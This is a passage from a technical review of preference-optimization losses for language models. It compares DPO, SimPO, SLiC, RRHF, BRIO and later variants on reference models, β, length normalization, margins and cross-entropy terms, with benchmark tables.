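The reply is convincing for models that sample their responses, but it does not help with beam search or other searches for the single most probable output, because in this example that output is the bad answer. SLiC was designed for that kind of decoding, and the ranking losses of SLiC-HF and RRHF are still meant to make likelihood track quality, while DPO's loss is not.

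The reply also does not explain all of the poor ranking. Chen and colleagues used their formula to calculate what a perfectly trained model would score on a set of pairs with available rater votes. For Zephyr 7B, the median ideal score over a range of β values was 99%, while the real model scored 42%. The four models they compared this way scored 19 to 59 percentage points below their median ideal scores.

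The ideal figures are probably too high. When all the raters of a pair agree, the formula treats the preference as almost certain, so a perfectly trained model would reverse nearly any order. But small groups of raters often agree by chance, as Azar and colleagues pointed out. Even so, the lowest ideal figure for Zephyr, at the least favourable β, is 90%, so most of the shortfall must come from training that stops well short of the optimum, as it must to avoid overfitting.

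Wills and colleagues avoid the issue in their theory of DPO by counting a pair as correct if the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher after training than under the reference model. The example pair passes this test but fails Chen and colleagues' test.

To see whether ranking accuracy reflects how much people like the responses, Chen and colleagues also compared it with win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to another model's. GPT-4 judged 500 responses from Pythia 2.8B at several points during DPO training. At first, the two measures rose together. Once the model's weights had moved far enough from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

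Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they multiplied Δ_ref by a factor between 0, which removes the reference model, and 2, which doubles its influence. The two measures moved together when the reference model had more influence. They suspect that making the gaps too large damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, since a model could classify responses very well and still write badly. *AMaPO* (2025) nevertheless uses it as the main tool for studying preference losses, arguing that it predicts performance while the KL divergence stays within a certain range.

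### How strong the anchor should be

Yixin Liu, BRIO's first author, studied this trade-off directly in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024). Liu, Liu and Cohan trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral and the other Tulu 2, on about 64,000 response pairs scored by GPT-4, and varied only β. The models' scores are from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 to compare a model's responses with GPT-4's own and corrects for the advantage of longer responses.

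| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Degenerate output | 68.0% |

Lowering β weakens the anchor to the reference model, and the models then rank responses by likelihood more accurately. Response quality also improves at first, but then falls steeply. Quality was best at a β of 0.01 for one model and 0.02 for the other, well below the 0.1 used for Zephyr and Tulu 2. At the β that gave the most accurate ranking, one of the models no longer wrote usable text.

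The ranking accuracy of the implicit reward, by contrast, hardly depends on β, staying between 72% and 77% for Mistral and between 75% and 78% for Tulu 2. At every setting, the models learn which response is better. With a low β, the likelihoods also reflect this ranking, because a low β forces them to change much more. At β = 0.01, reaching a loss of 0.313 on the example pair requires a gap of 100 between the two log-ratios, five times the gap needed to reverse the order.

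Liu, Liu and Cohan also looked at which tokens' probabilities changed most. Among common tokens, the end-of-response marker lost the most probability. It lost more when β was lower, so models with a weaker anchor wrote longer responses. They conclude that DPO's anchor, which applies to whole responses, does little to prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

### What fails without a reference model

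Removing the reference model from DPO's score leaves the loss −log σ(βΔ). Liu, Liu and Cohan show that the same derivation that leads from the RLHF objective to DPO also leads to this loss, if the KL penalty is replaced by a bonus for entropy, that is, for spreading probability widely. The optimum is then

π\*(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This is DPO's formula without π_ref, or equivalently with a reference model that assigns every possible text the same probability. Only the reward then favours fluent text. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs of 20 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. A single good response would need a reward about 216β higher than that of the nonsense to be as probable as all the nonsense combined.

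They compared this loss with DPO on the Mistral model, choosing the best β for each. They also tried a reference score that ignores the prompt, namely the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to the response as a text on its own:

| Reference score | AlpacaEval 2 | Ranking accuracy | Length, original = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet trained | 7.57 | 43.5% | 1.0 |
| π_ref(y\|x), as in DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 1.8 |
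| Probability of y without the prompt | 13.63 | 60.2% | 1.9 |
| None | 12.84 | 69.7% | 3.6 |

Of the three trained models, the one trained without a reference model ranked responses best but scored lowest, and its responses were more than three times as long as the original model's. Even a reference score that ignores the prompt kept the length under control. The loss without a reference model worked best at β = 100, where a pair has little further effect on training once the preferred response leads by a few hundredths. At that setting, the loss is nearly a hinge loss with no margin, which is RRHF's ranking loss without the division by length.

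Liu, Liu and Cohan used only 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-4 as the judge. Their comparison also leaves out additions, such as a cross-entropy term, that most methods without a reference model rely on. ORPO, one such method, scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, while Zephyr with DPO scored 13.42 at β = 0.1 and 16.25 at β = 0.01. Whether a method with a reference model outperforms one without can therefore depend on how carefully β is tuned.

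Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested the entropy bonus in reinforcement learning, where the model samples new responses throughout training. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. At a learning rate where training with a KL penalty was stable, all the models with an entropy bonus soon over-optimized the reward. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest and largest models were stable, but the smallest did equally well with the bonus set to zero, so the bonus didn't explain its stability. The middle-sized model over-optimized at every rate they tried and never beat its fine-tuned starting point. They ran each setting only once, which may be why the middle size did worst.

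These results are consistent with RRHF's online run and partly support the argument for sampling in advance. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that losses without a reference model work on fixed datasets because the data limit what the model can learn to exploit. A model that generates its own candidates during training can find the reward model's mistakes.

### Repairing the anchor

More recent work tries to keep a reference model's stability without inheriting its errors. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call the effect in the −40/−20 example *premature satisfaction*. It can occur wherever the reference model favours the rejected response. They found that the reference model did so for about 45% of pairs in a common training set, even after its own preference training.

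Their remedy, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative. On the example pair after training, the loss is then 1.313 instead of 0.313, and the pair's weight is 0.73 instead of 0.27. When the reference model ranks the pair correctly, the loss is unchanged. In a test with the same starting model and settings, ranking accuracy rose from 55.9% with DPO to 60.4% with HyPO, and a GPT-4 judge preferred HyPO's responses in 55.9% of comparisons. Yuan, Yu and colleagues acknowledge the risk that HyPO pushes harder in the wrong direction if the label is wrong and the reference model is right.

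*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a term that penalizes the response the reference model would write if it always chose the most probable next token. The term applies only while the model being trained assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the preferred one.

Another approach is to choose a better reference model. Liu, Liu and Cohan still trained the Mistral model but took the reference scores from a stronger model built on the same base, which raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 16.25 to 20.25. Using Llama 3 70B, a much stronger model from another family, as the reference gave only 15.37. For Tulu 2, which descends from Llama 2, the Llama 3 reference helped slightly and the Mistral reference hurt. They conclude that the reference model has to resemble the model being trained. Part of the Mistral model's gain may be imitation, because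 DPO's loss pulls Δ towards the reference model's gap, and 20.25 is just below the stronger Mistral model's own score of 20.55.

The reference model can also change during training, as in TR-DPO, which updates it as the trained model improves. In Yuan, Yu and colleagues' benchmark of four 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, TR-DPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.4 to 7.5 points, while SLiC-HF trailed DPO by 2.7 to 11.0 points. But SimPO, which has no reference model and relies on length normalization and a margin, also beat DPO on all four models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. A frozen reference model is therefore neither the only way to keep training stable nor clearly the best.

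Theory offers a reason to update the reference model during training, at least in reinforcement learning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem with a single prompt in which the starting model gives the best responses a probability of at least one in six. A basic reinforcement learning algorithm improves the average reward at every step, but it also drives the probability of the best response almost to zero, and recovering takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this. The penalty has to be weak to let the model improve enough in the end, and a weak penalty takes effect only after the probability has collapsed. The paper proves that repeatedly resetting the reference model to the latest version avoids the problem for a simplified class of models, because a strong penalty then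 still allows progress in small steps. These results do not cover DPO, which learns from fixed pairs.

None of these repairs makes likelihood track quality across a whole set of candidates, which was the aim of BRIO and SLiC. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) returns to that aim for translation. It has a model produce several translations of a sentence, scores them with a separate quality model, and trains the first model directly on the correlation between those scores and the translations' log-likelihoods. This correlation doesn't involve a reference model and, unlike a loss on pairs, it uses how much better one translation is than another. After training, the model's likelihood can also serve as an estimate of quality.

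## Length normalization and margins

DPO scores a response by a sum over its tokens and has no explicit margin. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) removes DPO's reference model, divides the score by response length and adds a margin. BRIO's loss already had both length normalization and a margin in 2022, and the methods in between kept one or neither.

| Loss | Divides log-likelihood by | Margin |
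|---|---|---|
| BRIO | A power of the length | δ times the difference in rank |
| SLiC, final models | Nothing | 10 |
| RRHF | The length | None |
| SLiC-HF | Nothing | 1 |
| DPO | Nothing | None |
| SimPO | The length | Tuned, usually 0.3 to 1.6 |

### How the first four methods chose

Liu and colleagues briefly justify dividing by length in BRIO as standard practice when comparing generated texts. They copied the length exponent, 0.6 for XSum and 2.0 for the other two datasets, from the beam search settings of the models they started from. An exponent of 1 gives the average log-probability per token. With an exponent of 2, the score overcorrects for length, so among summaries with the same average, the longest scores best.

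The exponent also sets the scale of the margin. Liu and colleagues searched margins between 0.00001 and 1 and chose 0.1 for XSum and 0.001 for the other datasets. With an exponent of 2, a 70-token summary with a log-likelihood of −35 scores only −0.007, so a margin of 0.001 is substantial. Comparing margins across papers requires checking what each loss divides the log-likelihood by.

Zhao and colleagues dropped the division by length in SLiC. As evidence that it had become unnecessary, they reported that turning off length normalization during decoding barely affected the calibrated models. Turning it off hurt the fine-tuned models most on CNN/DailyMail, where ROUGE-1 fell from 44.74 to 39.37. On XSum, whose target summaries are less than half as long, it fell only from 47.23 to 46.96. These results don't test normalization inside the loss.

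A ranking loss on summed log-likelihoods can train a model to correct for length without explicit normalization. If the better candidates tend to be longer, training raises their total log-likelihood until it exceeds that of the shorter ones. This works for summaries of one kind of document, which have similar lengths, but the correction can become excessive for chat responses, which range from one line to several pages.

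RRHF kept dividing log-probabilities by length but dropped the margin to avoid tuning it. SLiC-HF kept the margin and dropped length normalization. Its margin of 1 requires the preferred response to be about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one, far less than the factor of 22,000 required in the final SLiC models.

### One pair under four losses

Suppose the preferred response has 10 tokens and a log-likelihood of −12, and the rejected one has 20 tokens and −20. As a whole, the preferred response is about 3,000 times as probable. Per token, it is the less probable of the two, with an average of −1.2 against −1.0. At the start of training, the losses are:

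| Loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF, δ = 1 | max(0, 1 + 12 − 20) | 0 |
| RRHF, ranking term | max(0, −1.0 + 1.2) | 0.2 |
| DPO | −log σ(0) | 0.693 |
| SimPO, scale 2, δ = 1 | −log σ(2 × (−1.2 + 1.0) − 1) | 1.62 |

SLiC-HF's ranking loss is zero and produces no gradient, because the preferred response's total log-probability is 8 higher, well beyond the margin. RRHF compares average log-probabilities per token. The preferred response's average is 0.2 lower, so the ranking loss pushes the two averages together until they are equal. DPO's loss starts at 0.693 for every pair, whatever the likelihoods, because both log-ratios are initially zero. SimPO multiplies the 0.2 shortfall by 2 and adds the margin of 1, which gives a loss of −log σ(−1.4).

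BRIO's loss on this pair can be positive or zero, depending on the length exponent and the margin. With an exponent of 2.0 and a margin of 0.001, the scores are −0.12 and −0.05, and the loss is 0.071. With an exponent of 0.6 and a margin of 0.1, the scores are −3.01 and −3.31, and the loss is zero. The two responses score equally at an exponent of about 0.74. The exponent, which Liu and colleagues carried over from beam search, therefore determines whether the model needs correcting on this pair.

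### SimPO's loss and BRIO's

SimPO's loss is

−log σ(β [log π(y+|x)/|y+| − log π(y−|x)/|y−|] − δ)

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. Here β is only a scaling factor and has nothing to do with a reference model. The preferred response's scaled score has to lead by δ before the pair's weight in the gradient falls to one half, and after that the weight keeps shrinking.

With f for the average log-probability and g for f(y+) − f(y−), the loss can sit next to BRIO's loss for two neighbouring candidates, with BRIO's exponent set to 1:

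BRIO: max(0, δ − g)

SimPO: log(1 + exp(δ − βg))

The second expression is a smooth version of the first, with a scaling factor. SimPO thus has the form of BRIO's pairwise loss, with a logistic curve in place of the hinge and preference labels in place of ROUGE. This resemblance is between the formulas; Meng and colleagues built SimPO from DPO. They call its score similar to that of RRHF, an older method that took its ranking loss from BRIO. Among the newer losses, ORPO had returned to averages before SimPO. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) shows that ORPO is approximately a length-normalized DPO loss with the reference model removed.

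Meng and colleagues give two arguments for the average. The first is that it matches the quantity that guides generation, whereas DPO trains a ratio that generation doesn't use. The match holds for a beam search that ranks finished outputs by their average. But they sampled responses from their own models for one of the two main benchmarks and took the most probable token at each step for the other, and neither procedure compares whole responses.

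The second argument, about length, has better support. When the preferred response is longer, a loss on summed log-probabilities can rank it first only by inflating the probabilities of long text. To test this, Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a response's average log-probability and its length. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO, which was close to the fine-tuned model's. DPO's correlation falls between the two SimPO values because length affects the likelihoods under both the trained model and the reference model, and part of the effect cancels in their ratio. The log of that ratio is still a sum over tokens, so a long response tends to outweigh a short one in DPO's gradient.

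### The SimPO benchmark

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other losses on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the "Base" settings they fine-tuned a pretrained model on public chat data and then used existing preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a common dataset. In the "Instruct" settings they took the developers' chat model, had it write five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and paired the best with the worst according to a small reward model. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

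| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| R-DPO (DPO with a length penalty) | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
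| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO leads the best alternative by 3.6 to 4.8 points in every column. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder technical questions, it beat DPO in all four settings, by 1.2 to 7.5 points. In the Mistral Instruct setting, it scored 21.0 on Arena-Hard, below the 22.6 of CPO, a loss on summed log-likelihoods with a cross-entropy term. CPO's responses were about 50% longer, and Arena-Hard does not correct for length.

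Removing the division by length cut SimPO's score from 21.5 to 11.9 on Mistral Base and from 32.1 to 19.1 on Mistral Instruct, and the models wrote long, repetitive text. Some of that drop may be due to scale, since gaps between sums over hundreds of tokens are far larger than gaps between averages, and a scaling factor chosen for averages no longer fits. Setting the margin to zero lowered the scores less, to 16.8 and 30.9.

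These two reduced versions closely resemble the older losses. Without a margin, SimPO is a smooth form of RRHF's ranking term, yet it still scored about five points higher than RRHF in both settings. It differs from RRHF only in the shape of the loss curve, the scale and the absence of RRHF's cross-entropy term.

Larger margins steadily raised the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell. Chen and colleagues had found the same mismatch between ranking accuracy and win rate in DPO. Larger margins also lowered the likelihood of the preferred responses.

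### Tuning, length and the judge

The benchmark is less informative about RRHF and SLiC-HF than the table suggests. RRHF normally ranks six responses to a prompt, but here it had only two. The search for SLiC-HF tried margins only up to 2, while the final SLiC models had used 10.

Meng and colleagues also searched fewer hyperparameter settings for DPO than for SimPO. They tried three values of β for DPO and 12 combinations of scale and margin for SimPO, each with four learning rates. They say that careful tuning matters for every method and that earlier comparisons may have understated how well their baselines can perform.

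The learning rate alone can reverse SimPO's lead over DPO. In a later version of the Llama 3 Instruct experiment, with a stronger reward model choosing the pairs, SimPO scored 53.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO 48.2. Users of the released SimPO model then noticed that it had become worse at other tasks. Its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems had dropped from 78.5% to 57.4%. With half the learning rate, SimPO scored 77.0% on the mathematics problems but only 44.6 on AlpacaEval 2, below DPO's 48.2. Gemma 2 9B, a newer model, did not show this trade-off.

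In the same experiment, SimPO and DPO both had a raw win rate of 47.5%. SimPO scored higher only after the correction for length, because its responses averaged 1,777 characters and DPO's averaged 2,000. Matching DPO's quality with shorter responses is an improvement, but a smaller one than producing better responses.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues checked how much depends on the judge and the length of training. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with both losses and had two models judge the results:

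| Length-controlled win rate | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through the data, GPT-4 judge | 37.95 | 47.96 |
| Three passes, GPT-4 judge | 43.65 | 48.40 |
| One pass, Llama 3 70B judge | 55.46 | 61.94 |
| Three passes, Llama 3 70B judge | 60.13 | 60.90 |

SimPO's ten-point lead over DPO shrinks to less than one point when DPO trains for more passes and a different model judges the outputs. SimPO gains almost nothing from the extra passes, so comparing the two methods after a single pass favors SimPO.

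Meng and colleagues entered a Gemma 2 9B model trained with SimPO in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous responses. It ranked 25th, ahead of every other model under 10 billion parameters, while the original Gemma model ranked 36th. This confirms that SimPO improved the model, but the leaderboard had no DPO version to compare it with.

### Adding the parts to DPO

SimPO differs from DPO in three ways at once, so its scores don't show which change matters. Meng and colleagues later added the division and the margin to DPO separately, keeping the reference model:

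| Loss | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalization | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |

On Mistral Base, dividing by length accounts for 5.9 points of SimPO's 6.4-point gain, so the margin and the removal of the reference model add almost nothing. On Mistral Instruct, dividing by length makes DPO worse. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In the Base pairs, the preferred response tends to be longer, so normalization has a length bias to counter. In the Instruct pairs, one model wrote both responses and their lengths are similar.

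RainbowPO is a more systematic attempt at the same question. Zhao, Winata and colleagues started from a tuned DPO model with a score of 41.88 and added one component at a time. The last column averages the changes in raw and length-controlled win rates under both judges:

| Added to DPO | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +2.39 | +1.76 |
| More weight on pairs where the reference model is confident | −0.74 | +0.16 |
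| Pairs chosen by rejection sampling, as in RSO | +0.99 | +0.09 |
| Reference model mixed with a margin | −1.70 | +0.04 |
| Margin | −0.18 | −0.74 |
| Squared loss, as in IPO | −2.35 | −1.21 |

Each score has a standard error of nearly 0.8 points, so length normalization is the only addition with a clear benefit. It also shortened the average response from 2,169 characters to 1,942. The full RainbowPO loss, which combines length normalization with the weighting and the mixed reference model, scored 51.66. Removing length normalization from the full loss lowered the score by 6.0 points, more than removing either of the other two components. These results all come from one model and one benchmark, which Zhao, Winata and colleagues name as a limitation.

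A margin helps SimPO but does nothing for DPO. Both papers explain that the reference model's gap already gives DPO a separate margin for each pair, so adding a constant is redundant. SimPO has no reference model, so without the constant it would have no target beyond a tie.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues interpret SimPO's margin as an imaginary reference model that gives y+ the same average advantage over y− on every pair. A loss can then use a weighted mixture of the real and imaginary models, which keeps some of the real model's information about each pair while reducing the effect of its mistakes. In the example pair, the real reference model's scaled gap is −0.4 and SimPO's margin is 1, so an even mixture sets a target of 0.3. Adding such a mixture to length-normalized DPO raised the score from 44.27 to 47.45.

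### Back to a hinge

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, replaced SimPO's logistic curve with a hinge:

max(0, δ − [log π(y+|x)/|y+| − log π(y−|x)/|y−|])

They describe the result as "SimPO without β" and "SLiC-HF without λ", where λ is the weight of the cross-entropy term. For a single pair, it also equals BRIO's ranking loss with an exponent of 1, or RRHF's ranking term with the margin restored. On the example pair, a margin of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.7.

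Wu and colleagues prove that SimPO approaches RePO as its scaling factor grows, if the required gap between the averages stays fixed. A pair that falls short of that gap by 0.1 has a weight in SimPO's gradient of 0.55 at a scale of 2, 0.73 at 10 and practically 1 at 100. A pair that exceeds the gap by 0.1 has weights of 0.45, 0.27 and practically 0 at the same scales. They also found that SimPO's scores improved as they raised the scale from 1 to 10, so the best-performing versions of SimPO were already close to a hinge.

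| AlpacaEval 2 | DPO | SimPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 20.3 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, stronger reward model | 48.2 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.6 |

RePO scores only slightly higher than SimPO, but it has one setting to tune instead of two. In one run, 48% of the pairs had passed the margin and dropped out of training by step 200, and 58% had by step 400. This did not hurt the model's performance. Adding the same cutoff to DPO raised its score from 48.2 to 50.3 on Llama 3 and from 70.4 to 73.8 on Gemma 2.

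SLiC-HF also uses a hinge, and it scored 33.9 in the third of these settings. Since both losses are hinges, the shape of the loss can't explain the 24-point gap between SLiC-HF and RePO. The two losses differ in length normalization, the size of the margin and the cross-entropy term.

RePO's performance still depends on its margin. Scores rose as Wu and colleagues increased the margin from zero and fell when it was too large, although 0.5 worked reasonably well for three model families. They got better results by starting at 1.0 and lowering the margin to 0.2 during training. They argue this works because a model needs strong corrections early on and is more likely to overfit later.

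### Margins that differ from pair to pair

The variable margins in BRIO and SLiC depend on how much better one candidate is than the other. *AMaPO* instead sets the margin by how badly the model currently ranks the pair.

The reasoning is that a fixed margin wastes effort on pairs that are already in the right order but have not yet reached it. DPO's built-in margin has the opposite fault, premature satisfaction, when the reference model prefers the worse response. AMaPO starts from SimPO's loss and computes the scaled gap r for every pair in a training batch, along with the batch's mean μ and standard deviation s. The margin comes from

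m = μ(μ − r)/s

A pair's margin is βe^m if m is positive and zero otherwise. With β = 2, a batch mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the example pair has a gap of r = −0.4 and m = 0.45, so its margin is 3.1. A pair whose gap is above the batch mean gets no margin. If the label is wrong, the margin pushes hardest in the wrong direction, much like HyPO's correction.

AMaPO scored 26.4 on Llama 3 Base, compared with 22.0 for SimPO, and led SimPO by 1.4 to 2.8 points in the other three settings of the SimPO benchmark. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can identify the better of two responses, AMaPO's average accuracy with Llama 3 Base was 58.6%, compared with 56.9% for SimPO and 54.6% for DPO. All three scored far below the 50% expected from guessing on the hard cases, where the better response has the worse style. AMaPO chose correctly in 25.4% of these, SimPO in 23.3% and DPO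 in 15.0%.

Two details weaken the case for adaptive margins. On Llama 3 Instruct, several simplified versions scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than the full method. For example, dropping the rule that gives well-ranked pairs no margin raised the score from 46.1 to 48.6. The baselines are also not new evidence, because the AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO, SLiC-HF, IPO, CPO and SimPO are the same as in the SimPO paper's main table. Two of these scores, both for Llama 3 Base, are listed under other methods in the SimPO paper's appendix. Several papers that agree on how far SLiC-HF trails DPO may therefore be reporting the same set of experiments.

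### Length-normalized DPO in open training recipes

Developers who publish their full training procedure have mostly had to deal with length. The open model Tulu 2 was trained with plain DPO, and its report, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), notes that DPO made the model's answers longer. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes trials of DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO for the next version. Only length-normalized DPO beat the starting model overall, and it was used to train the final models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. SimPO's failure in these trials is a useful check on its benchmark results, because the developers had no stake in either method.

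*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, follows Tulu 3 in using length-normalized DPO, here for eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from families including Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and SmolLM. Unlike this variant, plain DPO does not divide by length, so the paper's description of it as "inherently length-normalized" holds only in the weak sense that the reference model cancels part of the effect of length.

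Seven of those eight models use a β of 5, compared with the 0.1 common in plain DPO, but this β multiplies a per-token average instead of a sum. For two responses of 250 tokens each, it has the same effect as a β of 0.02 in plain DPO, and for two of 500 tokens, the same as 0.01. Liu, Liu and Cohan's two models did best with plain DPO at those values. Part of what length normalization contributed to these recipes may therefore be a weaker pull towards the reference model, which developers could also have had by lowering β in plain DPO.

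## Cross-entropy training on good responses

BRIO, SLiC, RRHF and SLiC-HF all combined the ranking loss with a cross-entropy term, which is ordinary next-token training on one good output. DPO dropped this term in 2023, and SimPO and RePO also lack it. Within a year of DPO, several groups had put it back, mainly because DPO often made the preferred responses less probable.

### Why the ranking losses had the term

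Mixed losses of this kind are older than BRIO. Zhao and colleagues recount in the SLiC paper that Paulus and colleagues (2018) trained a summarizer by reinforcement learning on ROUGE, found that its summaries were not always readable, and did better with a mixed objective. Liu and colleagues followed Edunov and colleagues in combining the two losses for BRIO. They argue that because a model generates one token at a time, it needs accurate probabilities for single tokens as well as a good ranking of whole summaries.

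They kept the cross-entropy term at a weight of 1 and varied the weight of the ranking loss on CNN/DailyMail:

| Weight of the ranking loss | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (BART) | 44.29 |
| 0.1 | 45.08 |
| 1 | 46.01 |
| 10 | 47.22 |
| 100 | 47.78 |
| 1000 | 46.83 |
| Ranking loss only, choosing among BART's summaries | 47.28 |

The last row is not comparable with the others because that model can no longer write its own summaries. At a weight of 1000, the model still writes better summaries than BART, so a small share of cross-entropy training is enough to preserve this ability.

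BRIO's best weight on the ranking loss is 100, but length normalization greatly reduces its effect on CNN/DailyMail. There, BRIO divides each log-likelihood by the square of the summary's length, which is 4,900 for a 70-token summary. By the published formulas, one pair then contributes a gradient of magnitude 100/4,900, or about 0.02, with respect to that summary's log-likelihood, while the cross-entropy term contributes a gradient of magnitude 1 with respect to the target text's. On XSum, the length exponent is 0.6, so a 30-token summary's log-likelihood is divided by only 7.7, and the same weight gives a gradient of magnitude 13.

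### Why SLiC could almost do without it

In SLiC's comparison of regularizers, calibration without a regularizer achieved about 85% of the gain it achieved with cross-entropy (3.48% against 4.06%). The effect of the cross-entropy term depended on the dataset. On XSum, calibration raised ROUGE-1 from 47.23 to 48.11 with the term but only to 47.51 without it. On the Reddit stories, adding the term lowered ROUGE-1 from 30.73 to 29.96.

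Neither paper explains why BRIO lost the ability to generate and SLiC did not, but one conjecture is that BRIO required larger changes. With a margin of 0.001 and an exponent of 2, BRIO requires the best of sixteen 70-token summaries to lead the worst by about 74 in log-likelihood, while the final SLiC models required a lead of 10. This would not explain a failure on XSum, where BRIO's largest required lead is about 12.

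The choice of candidates may also matter. SLiC's candidates came from plain beam search, so the model already gave them very high probability, and favouring the better ones kept probability on fluent text. BRIO used diverse beam search, which made its candidates differ more from one another. The disagreement may also be smaller than it sounds, since BRIO reports no ROUGE score for text generated by the ranking-only model.

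### Which output to imitate

BRIO and SLiC applied the cross-entropy term to the target text, and RRHF applied it to the response with the highest reward. Yuan and colleagues added RRHF's two losses without weighting them. Following BRIO, they tried ranking weights of 10 and 100, but got worse results in preliminary experiments. RRHF divides log-probabilities by plain length, so these weights do not correspond to BRIO's. Their ablation removed the ranking loss but not the cross-entropy term, so the term's own contribution to RRHF is unknown.

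In the SLiC-HF experiments, Zhao and colleagues compared both choices. The figures are the share of cases in which their ranking model preferred the trained model's summary to the target text:

| Source of the order | Cross-entropy on target texts | Cross-entropy on best candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking model | 86.21% | 85.51% |
| Reward model | 82.42% | 83.52% |

The differences are small and point in opposite directions, so SLiC-HF can work without human-written summaries. Cross-entropy training alone achieved much less. Further fine-tuning on the best of eight candidates reached 65.43%, and doing so on the summaries people had preferred in the published comparisons reached only 51.65%. People had preferred each of those summaries to just one alternative, which might have been poor.

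### How both likelihoods can fall

Nothing in the DPO loss keeps the preferred responses probable. Two lines show why:

loss = ℓ(log π(y+|x) − log π(y−|x))

[log π(y+|x) − c] − [log π(y−|x) − c] = log π(y+|x) − log π(y−|x)

Lowering the log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses by the same amount does not change the DPO loss or the hinge losses of SLiC and SLiC-HF. Suppose the margin is 10 and the log-likelihoods are −40 for the preferred response and −38 for the rejected one, which gives a hinge loss of 12. If they fall to −60 and −70, the hinge loss drops to zero, even though the preferred response has become almost 500 million times less probable. Cross-entropy training on the preferred response would add 20 to the loss and so discourage this change.

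The formula allows the preferred response's probability to fall, but it does not explain why training would lower it when every step pushes it up. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) traces the cause to how a model computes its probabilities. The model holds a vector for every token and computes another for the current context, and a token's score is the inner product of the two.

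In a toy version with one-dimensional vectors, let "Yes" be 1, "No" be −1 and "Never" be −1.5. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context vector in the direction of their difference, −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5. If the context vector rises by 1, the score of "No" falls by 1, that of "Never" falls by 1.5, and that of "Yes" rises by 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but most of the probability goes to "Yes".

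Real models behave this way too. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, allowed one-token answers, and trained with DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while the probability of variants of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.98 to 0.39, and the answers that became more likely included "No" and "Never". Earlier papers had blamed the drop on limited model capacity, training with many examples, or responses with many tokens. Since it also happens with a single prompt and one-token answers, neither many examples nor many tokens are necessary to cause it.

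For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. They add up the model's internal vectors for each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They then trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by score. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses' likelihood fell, while in the low-scoring groups it rose. Pal and colleagues (2024) had suggested that the fall comes from pairs that differ in only a few words, but Razin and colleagues found that this kind of similarity did not predict it.

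### When the fall does harm

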